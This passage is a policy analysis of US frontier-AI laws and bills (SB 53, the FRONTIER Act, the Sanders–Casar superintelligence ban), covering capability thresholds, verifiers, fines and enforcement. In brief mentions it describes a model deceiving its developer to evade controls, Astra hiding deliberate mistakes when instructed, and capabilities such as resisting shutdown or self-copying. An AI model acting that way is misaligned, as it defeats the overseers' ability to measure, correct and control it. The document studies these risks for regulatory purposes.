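The attorney general could also claim that the announcement was misleading. The 41% figure is accurate, so the case would rest on the conclusion the developer drew from it and on its omission of the stronger result. The developer would invoke the good-faith exception, which also requires the statement to have been reasonable. A team that sincerely believed the 41% result would lose the exception if no competent evaluator would have relied on such a test. Industry practice could help establish what is reasonable. Signatories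 to the EU's Code of Practice promise at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it compared Astra with its own biological thresholds. SB 53 doesn't define "materially" or specify who has to prove good faith, so a court might look to securities-fraud cases.

| What the attorney general must show | Records that would show it | Where they might come from |
|---|---|---|
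| SB 53 covers the developer and the model | Training logs, cloud bills, the previous year's accounts | The developer and its suppliers |
| What the framework promised at release | Dated copies of the framework and notices of changes | The developer's website and web archives |
| What the developer claimed | The transparency report, including redacted parts | The website, and the full version the developer must keep |
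| The 41% test was weaker than promised | Logs of the model version, tools, prompts and attempts | An employee, or the developer under a court order |
| The claim was unreasonable or in bad faith | The 58% result, messages about it, records of the release decision | An employee, or the developer under a court order |
| The error mattered | The safeguards required at 50%, and those the developer used | The framework and the company's security staff |

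Public documents show what a developer promised and what it claims, but the most important evidence is inside the company. SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to test a model or generally require developers to keep their test logs. The attorney general would have to rely on ordinary powers to demand documents, and would need some reason to ask for records of a test that the developer never mentioned.

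A whistleblower could provide that reason. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes biology evaluators. They can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the act. If the company then fires an evaluator who can show that the disclosure contributed to the decision, it has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's definition of a protected employee doesn't mention outside contractors, so an evaluator from another organisation might see both results but have less protection.

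Incident reports would be less useful here. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk caused harm. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A poor biological test would not by itself count as an incident. An incident report might show that the model was more dangerous than the developer had claimed, but possibly only after an attack.

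The confidential summaries about internal use might reveal the problem sooner. If the developer had cited the 58% result in a summary and 41% in public, the contradiction would be strong evidence. SB 53 limits access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and its clause on passing reports to other agencies doesn't mention the summaries. New York's act is better on this point because it directs the new office to consider sending such summaries to the attorney general. An Illinois auditor might also find the second test while reviewing the company's records.

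The case is much harder to prove if nobody ran the second test. The attorney general could still show that the developer broke its promise about tools and effort, but would need an expert to test the model again to show that it was over the threshold. The developer might argue that the expert used methods that weren't available at release. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to discourage a second test.

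Two violations would cost the developer at most $2 million, less than an hour of its revenue and far below the EU's maximum fine. A public finding that it misled people about biological weapons might hurt it more than the fine, particularly if customers or investors sued under other laws.

### The incentive to write a vague threshold

The hypothetical developer was unusually easy to sue because its framework contained a number and a promise about elicitation. If it had promised only to apply safeguards when, "in our holistic judgment", a model significantly helps novices, it could answer the first claim by pointing out that it had exercised its judgment. A precise framework exposes a developer to penalties with no good-faith defence, and the developer can avoid most of this exposure by writing a vague one.

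OpenAI's framework uses inexact terms such as "many" hardened systems and leaves the final decision to holistic judgment. SB 53 didn't cause OpenAI to choose those terms, because the company published the framework before the law passed, but the law gives it little reason to make the wording more exact. The laws also do little to stop a developer from weakening a promise. They would allow a change like Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause if the developer published the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

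Very high thresholds carry somewhat more legal risk. The framework's thresholds are supposed to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and state law defines that risk as starting at 50 casualties. A developer that set its threshold at a model capable of killing a million people would have trouble arguing that it had complied. It could truthfully say that a model was below its threshold, but if it also said that the model posed no catastrophic risk, the attorney general could test that statement against the statutory definition.

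Supporters of these laws can reply that publishing thresholds lets people compare developers and press those with the weakest thresholds to improve them. This is plausible in biology, where OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish known weapons from new ones. It is much less plausible for AI research, where Anthropic's threshold is based on a speed-up and OpenAI's on a comparison with a human assistant, so nobody can tell which is stricter.

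Comparison also leads to tighter rules only if someone has the job of tightening them. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of who is covered, and consider whether outsiders can verify coverage, but it has no duty to review capability thresholds. New York's office has a broader role, because it will publish recommended changes to the law each year from 2028. The state could also argue that a vague threshold doesn't comply at all, based on the words "in detail" in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A court might not agree that "many" is too vague, but a developer that publishes one framework for the whole country would still have to write it with New York's law in mind.

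Under the current wording, the worry about vague thresholds is stronger than the reply to it, and New York's rulemaking power is the best available remedy. The office could require each developer to report, for every threshold, the harness, the number of attempts and the highest score obtained by any method. Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but a developer whose highest score was 58% could not withhold that result without lying.

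## The FRONTIER Act bill and its licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would go further than the three state laws by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed outsider to judge whether their thresholds and safeguards are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the outsiders.

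### Who the bill covers and who sets the thresholds

The bill uses the same definition of a frontier developer as the states, based on training compute above 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

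Because a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, a company that has spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report when it released a model. But it wouldn't need a framework, an audit or a verifier, however capable the model it used internally. The state laws have a similar gap, since their heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue.

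The Under Secretary can raise these coverage thresholds but can't lower them. Raising them would help if training at 10^26 operations became routine and harmless. But if better algorithms let someone build a dangerous model with half that compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

As in the states, large developers write their own capability thresholds into a frontier AI framework and must follow it. Unlike the state laws, the bill requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. Those rules could require every developer to state its harness, number of attempts and highest score, or prohibit thresholds that rest entirely on "holistic judgment". It is less clear that they could set a level of capability. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power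 as "narrow", and a developer would probably cite that description if it challenged such a rule in court.

The bill also leaves unclear whether frameworks must meet its minimum requirements. According to the summary, they must, but the requirements are not mentioned in section 4, which contains both the duty to have a framework and the fines for breaking it. A court would probably read section 4 together with the section that sets the requirements, though Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

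### Following the framework and having a good one

Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need a continuing adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), the kind of body that California will license for voluntary verification.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
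| Question | Did the developer substantially follow its framework? | Do the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Limits on access | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying | Security rules must be "narrowly tailored" |
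| Ban on financial ties and results-based fees | In the bill | Left to regulations |

As in Illinois, a developer could pass the compliance audit with thresholds that are far too high. The IVO would have to judge the thresholds themselves, which no state law assigns anyone to do.

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model would pass if the IVO expected $30 billion in benefits. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be $40 billion and the model would fail.

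Nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster to within a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of this kind were still too unreliable to base decisions on, yet the bill would base the most important private judgement in the system on one. The bill also doesn't specify whose forecast of the benefits counts. The developer will have the best data and a strong incentive to be optimistic. The standard would allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a mediocre one. This makes economic sense, but it may not persuade people who bear the risk and get little of the benefit.

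The IVO still needs capability tests, because the chance of a disaster depends partly on what the model can do. The bill leaves the choice of tests to the IVO.

### The verifier's powers

An applicant for a licence submits a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrective action, and which staff and subcontractors will do the work. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses have acceptable safeguards. Given the state of the science, an honest applicant might struggle to promise that. Developers' duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed no one.

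Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted the licensed-verifier model, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. Competing organisations could improve their methods as the science changed. This would help with benchmarks that stop being useful within months, as ARC-AGI-3 did, because an IVO could replace them without waiting for Congress. But two IVOs might test the same model with different harnesses and reach opposite findings, and a developer could then choose the method that suits it. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow these differences.

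Once hired, an IVO can request unredacted materials, records, and access to staff and systems. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. The IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. In the made-up California case, where one team reported a score of 41% and another had obtained 58%, an IVO could ask for every run on those laboratory problems and find the second result.

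The verifier would have to think to ask about the second test, though, while an evaluator embedded in the company might hear about it informally. The EU's July regulation is also more explicit than the bill about the technical access an evaluator can demand.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records. This criticism is fair because the bill does not require developers to log each capability test as it runs. Developers and IVOs must keep assessment reports and the supporting material for at least five years, but a team could still discard an awkward result before the IVO arrived.

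The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has less opportunity to negotiate the wording. A senior official at the IVO must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.

The IVO doesn't have to wait six months if a model changes. When new information undermines an earlier finding, it has seven days to file a supplemental report, and the developer must answer to the government within 21 days of receiving it. These deadlines may still be too slow. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. If the bill had been in force and an IVO had withdrawn its approval of OpenAI's safeguards that day, the supplemental report would have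 been due by 14 August. If OpenAI had received it on 14 August, its answer would have been due by 4 September, the day after it launched the model. The bill doesn't require the IVO's approval before a release.

If inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", the IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches that conclusion, so an IVO that is nervous about making a referral could delay reaching it. The term is also ambiguous. The bill defines it as any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Read literally, this might include any dangerous model with poor safeguards, but a narrower reading would require someone to be about to use the model.

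Below that level, an unfavorable assessment has little force. The developer must explain how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, but section 5 sets no fine for rejecting them. The Under Secretary must write provisions on when corrective action is mandatory, but that instruction appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so it may not apply to developers. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

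### The developer chooses and pays

The developer hires the IVO whose judgement it must accept. Several clauses are meant to protect the IVO's independence. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and follow rules on conflicts of interest, including disclosure of their funding. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if a material change compromises that independence. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs are independent in practice.

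The most promising protection is that an IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a selfish reason to put its criticisms in writing. The rule can apply without a disaster, but someone must discover that the safeguards were inadequate, and a lax IVO might keep its clients happy for years before anyone checked. If only two IVOs are licensed, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to make a finding that would remove one.

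The bill bans financial ties and results-based fees in its clause on compliance audits but doesn't repeat those bans for IVOs. The Under Secretary could add them by regulation, but the omission is odd because IVOs have the more important job. The bill also doesn't stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a harsh report. It doesn't set IVO fees, require developers to rotate IVOs or let the regulator choose them.

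The market for verification will probably be small. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the bill's targets as a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If six very large developers were split equally among three IVOs, an IVO that lost one client would lose about half its income from this work. It would therefore have a financial reason to avoid unfavorable reports even if its fee didn't depend on the results. Experiments on auditor pay suggest that such incentives affect what auditors report.

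The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model an IVO assessed contributes to a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's rules has a complete defence. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity also removes one reason for IVOs to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence matters more. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, but section 5 sets fines only for developers. Prosecutors might still be able to use general laws against lying to the government.

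### The price of a false report

The bill prohibits a developer from knowingly making inaccurate statements in a transparency report or conveying a false impression. The ban on false impressions is useful because an accurate 41% can mislead if the developer leaves out the 58%. The rule is narrower than California's because it doesn't cover a misleading blog post or interview, and the government must prove knowledge. Like SB 53, it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For very large developers, a separate clause penalises material misstatements and omissions in their responses to an IVO's assessment, without requiring proof of knowledge.

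The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as another one. If a false report stands for 180 days and the developer has a 20% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, the expected cost is:

0.20 × 180 × $1 million = $36 million

If the developer gained $500 million by releasing the model early and skipping expensive safeguards, the maximum fine of $180 million wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, the daily fine would have to be almost $14 million for the expected fine to match the gain.

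Even the $36 million figure depends on an interpretation of the law that favours the government. The developer could argue that it broke the rule once, on the day it published the report, and that leaving the report online isn't a fresh violation. But the government could find several violations in the same deception if the developer published a false transparency report, misled the government when responding to an assessment, and withheld records from the IVO.

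| Violations | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 20% detection | Expected fine at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, counted on one day | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| One, lasting 180 days | $180 million | $36 million | $108 million |
| Three, each lasting 180 days | $540 million | $108 million | $324 million |

None of the expected fines reaches $500 million. A good IVO might raise the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, but it would do more good by finding the problem before release, when the developer hasn't gained anything yet.

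The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to comply with the law. If the $500 million arrives evenly over 360 days and an injunction stops it halfway through, a developer that is caught keeps $250 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, a developer's expected gain falls to 0.8 × $500 million + 0.2 × $250 million, or $450 million, still far more than the expected fine.

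An emergency order could make misreporting unprofitable. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, which would cost the developer of a model that earns $50 million a day up to $2.25 billion in revenue. If every detected misreport led to a 45-day order, this would add $450 million to the expected loss, and the order and the fine together would outweigh the gain. If only one detected misreport in ten led to an order, it would add $45 million, and misreporting would again be profitable.

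Most misreports probably wouldn't justify an emergency order. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, so the developer may be subject to one before the uncertainty is resolved. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include an assessment that applies them. This commits the Secretary, to a modest degree, to methods chosen in advance, but the Secretary can avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

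Violating an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, which is less than the hypothetical model earns. The criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison, would give executives a stronger reason to obey.

This calculation assumes a developer that cares only about money. OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical shows that a company can report an inconvenient result without the threat of a fine, and customers may punish a dishonest developer more than a court would. But a law has to deter the least scrupulous company it covers, and these fines are too small to do that. Linking the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, would be a simple improvement.

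### Government review as a rival

Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed mandatory government review of AI models. Public reviewers wouldn't depend on a developer for their next contract, and they could apply the same test to every company. They would need skilled staff, secure computers and enough time with each model. The UK's AI Security Institute has unusually good access but couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent before its release. The European Commission has extensive legal powers to test models but had not announced an evaluation by early December. A government reviewer may also face political pressure to approve a national champion or to punish a company that has displeased the president.

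The FRONTIER Act leaves the government rather dependent on the private verifiers (IVOs). The Under Secretary can read their unredacted reports and order another assessment, but has no express power to test a model directly. It would be better if the IVOs kept doing the continuous work and a small government team had the power to repeat some of their tests without warning. An IVO that expected the government to check its results would have less freedom to please its client.

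Other proposals focus more on what happens after a failure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a roadmap from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that calls for mandatory incident reporting, a government power to halt catastrophically risky models, and AI liability rules. Liability could make a developer pay for harm beyond the amount of a capped fine. It works poorly for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

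### Preemption and the bill's prospects

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. New York's new office would lose much of its role, including the power to demand more detail about vague thresholds, and that work would fall to the federal Under Secretary.

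Whistleblowers could also be worse off. The bill's June discussion draft included protections for them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but H.R. 9925 has none. California's protections might survive because they don't fall clearly within the three areas, but employees of developers elsewhere might have no equivalent. This omission is serious because it would make it harder for a regulator to learn about a suppressed test.

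The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, while section 9 has no time limit. The industry wants one set of rules. At a 1 December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern is weaker for this bill, because its heavier duties apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI. At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

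Trahan has moved towards Butler's position. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text wasn't public by the end of November. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which could be hard when one requires faster incident reports and another requires better audits.

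According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the revision would also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors largely without people. Developers would have to disclose such work and have it audited. An audit would be particularly valuable here because outsiders can't see how much of a developer's research its models are doing. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

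The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but the hearing doesn't appear to have taken place by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair the committee (Keith 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If the current Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce a new bill.

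## The proposed criminal ban on artificial superintelligence

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer build a model of any ability if its safeguards were good enough. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban the most capable systems regardless of their safeguards and imprison people who build them. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled the bill on 23 September.

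### What the bill would ban

The sponsors' own description of "artificial superintelligence" changed in those three weeks. The earlier wording is from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later wording is from their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
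|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance | Abilities that exceed it |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems one step away | Covers a system that "can easily be modified" to qualify | No mention |
| Power over humanity | Can disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

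A system would qualify either by outperforming people broadly or by having enough power over humanity.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

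Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

### What a criminal court would need

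An American court can strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves prosecutors to make up the standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court saw no general problem with applying an inexact standard, such as "substantial risk", to what a defendant actually did. The superintelligence ban falls between these two cases, because prosecutors would test a real system but might have to compare it with an imaginary human.

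Prosecutors would also have to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that the system met the definition. A finding by the new department wouldn't settle that question, because the defendant could call other experts who relied on different tests.

### "Match or exceed human cognitive performance"

To test this, an evaluator would choose tasks, recruit people, and compare their results with the system's under the same limits on time and tools. The department would be the obvious evaluator, since the sponsors want it to monitor frontier systems at every stage. Developers would need to run the same test earlier to find out whether their work was legal.

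The law would have to specify which people the AI is compared with. A free phone app translates Korean better than the average adult, who can't translate it, but may do worse than a professional translator. Department rules could name the comparison group, the tasks and the required margin, and a court would be much more likely to accept the ban if the department published those rules before prosecutors charged anyone.

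The word "match" in the September summary would have extended the ban beyond superintelligence to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AGI, which performs at human level in all cognitive domains, from superintelligence, which is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar published the summary, and a prosecutor could have quoted the OpenAI president's remark that Astra might be AGI.

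The word "exceeds" is better, but a system that scores one point above people exceeds them, and most tests have a margin of error larger than that. In a criminal trial, the burden of proof means that doubt about the result helps the defendant. That is fair to a person facing prison, but a cautious rule for a dangerous capability would resolve the doubt the other way.

### "A broad range of domains"

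A test of breadth needs a list of domains, and whoever writes the list can change the result. If the department lists ten fields and a system beats people in five of them, including mathematics, that isn't "most". If the department then splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same system beats people in seven fields out of twelve, and building it becomes a crime. "Tasks" would be even easier to manipulate because nobody can count them all, and "a broad range" doesn't require a majority.

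Proving superiority in many fields at once is also difficult. Imagine a list of 20 fields, so that "most" means 11, and a test in each field that detects a real advantage 80% of the time. If a system truly outperforms people in exactly 11 fields, and the results are independent, the chance that all 11 tests detect it is:

0.8^11 ≈ 0.09

The prosecution would prove its case about 9% of the time, ignoring false positives in the other fields. If the system led in 15 fields, the chance of detecting at least 11 of them would be about 84%, so in practice the ban would apply to systems well past the threshold.

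Counting fields also gives them equal weight. A system that outperforms everyone at hacking and AI research but is mediocre at everything else would fall outside the ban, even though it might be more dangerous than one that excels at law, history and 12 other subjects. Congress could instead list the few fields that matter and ban systems that outperform everyone in any of them.

### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

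Without this phrase, a developer could stop just short of the threshold, or ship a system with one tool removed, and let customers bring it over the threshold. To test whether the phrase applies to a system, the department would need the model's weights and a team that tried to improve the system within a fixed budget. The budget matters because a $1 million change is easy for OpenAI but impossible for a student. Changing the harness alone raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, and any reasonable definition of "easily" would include that change.

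A court would also need to know what date to use when judging how easily a model could be improved. Someone may discover a cheap way to improve an old model years after its release, when thousands of people have copies of its weights. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists acquiring and distributing among the acts the bill would prohibit, so those people might then possess something illegal. Fair notice would require judging each person by the methods publicly known when they acted.

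### Disempowerment and the warning signs

Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The department could test whether the system has some of the necessary skills, such as breaking into networks, copying itself to other computers or resisting shutdown, but experts would then have to judge whether these skills together would be enough. A jury would hear competing forecasts of an event that has never happened. Still, this part of the definition addresses the danger directly and doesn't depend on anyone's list of fields.

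Roll Call reports that the proposal would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Evaluators can test for these much more easily than for superintelligence itself, but existing models may already have some of them. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and Astra hid deliberate mistakes when OpenAI instructed it to. Read literally, "deceive humans" might cover any chatbot that can bluff in a card game.

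Stan describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign, which could lead to an inspection. A ban on precursors would be much stricter and could make today's leading models illegal. Casar's statement that the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity to develop biochemical weapons supports the stricter reading.

### What the defendant knew, and when

Someone who makes a nerve agent usually knows what they are making, but an AI developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. By then, the developer has already done what a ban on development forbids. The sponsors want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the destruction may come too late. Scher and colleagues fear that humanity couldn't recover from a failure to control such a system.

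Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting alone, could face prison if they "recklessly" violate the law. In American criminal law, a reckless person generally knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove only that an executive knew there was a serious chance the model would be superintelligent, not that the executive knew it would be. Useful evidence would include forecasts based on smaller models, warnings from the safety team, and test results from earlier in the same training run.

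A company that made no forecasts would leave less evidence, so the threat of prison would add to the existing incentive not to test. An executive could also argue that the risk was justified because a less careful rival was about to build the same thing. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring forecasts and tests, and by protecting developers that stop training when a result passes a set level, report it within a few days and hand over the model.

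Congress could also impose the prison sentence for disobeying an order. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, change them or disable them. If an executive ignored a written order, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the order existed and that the executive knowingly disobeyed it. This would be the simplest criminal case to prove under the bill, but the department would first have to discover the system.

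According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would also penalise anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. A charge of attempt would avoid most of the measurement problem, because a person can attempt to build a superintelligence and fail. Prosecutors would normally have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues observe that many AI companies openly aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, though those companies would presumably change their stated aims after the law passed. A company's use of the word "superintelligence" may also be weak evidence of intent, because President Trump has directed his administration to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

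### Two designs that start with compute

Laws against nuclear weapons are easier to enforce because inspectors can weigh uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, which a developer can calculate before a run begins. The Sanders–Casar pause already depends on training compute, so it would be much easier to enforce than the permanent ban.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the bill. It would use compute to decide which systems the government tests, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress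 would have to approve it.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over weights, code and training data on request. The department's testers would use methods at least as strong as the attacks they expect in the real world, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. A developer that didn't take part couldn't release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act sets the same amount as its maximum.

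A court could enforce this requirement without deciding what a superintelligence is, because the offence is refusing to cooperate. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that took part and got a terrible result could still release its model. The department would use the results to advise Congress, within 360 days of enactment, on standards, licensing and even nationalisation. This is a sensible way to learn how to write a capability threshold, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building or selling a superintelligence in the meantime.

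Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute produces dangerous abilities. The open models DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24) were already trained with more compute than the upper limit.

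To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips from the factory and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A rough calculation shows why 16 is a plausible number. If each chip is rated at 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that, a run of 10^24 operations would take:

10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

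A small hidden cluster could complete a run of 10^22 operations in 18 days, so it could easily exceed the monitoring limit. Ten such clusters could reach the threshold for the ban in six months if their owners could train one model across all of them.

| | Sanders–Casar ban | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Draft international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Meeting the definition of superintelligence | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^24 operations |
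| When a developer can know it applies | Perhaps only after testing the system | Before training | Before training |
| What an enforcer has to prove | The system's abilities and the defendant's state of mind | That the developer didn't take part | How much compute the run used |
| Main gap | Disputed measurements | Dangerous models may still go on sale | Better algorithms |

If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce what 8 × 10^24 produces today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence. But this ban would again be vague, because a scientist who finds a more efficient way to train small models may not know whether the discovery counts as such an advance.

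### Whether the ban would deter anyone

Supporters can argue that a clear prohibition would work even before anyone agreed on a test. Building a frontier system takes investors, chip suppliers and hundreds of skilled staff, and many of them would avoid a project that might be a crime. Executives would also risk prison, a penalty their company can't take on for them. Even a 5% chance of the maximum sentence amounts to an expected year in prison. On this view, an unclear threshold is useful because careful lawyers would tell their clients to stay well below it.

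The sponsors also argue that voluntary promises have failed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes past pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and claims that none has taken "meaningful steps" to back them up. That is too harsh on OpenAI, given its training pauses in August. But OpenAI itself decided when to resume, which supports the case for giving that decision to someone else. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes statements supporting the bill from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

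The deterrence argument is strongest for large American companies and weakest for secret projects and foreign governments. A vague threshold would also deter harmless research, and a court might strike it down. The compute-based pause would deter the same companies with less legal risk, at least until the department had written its tests.

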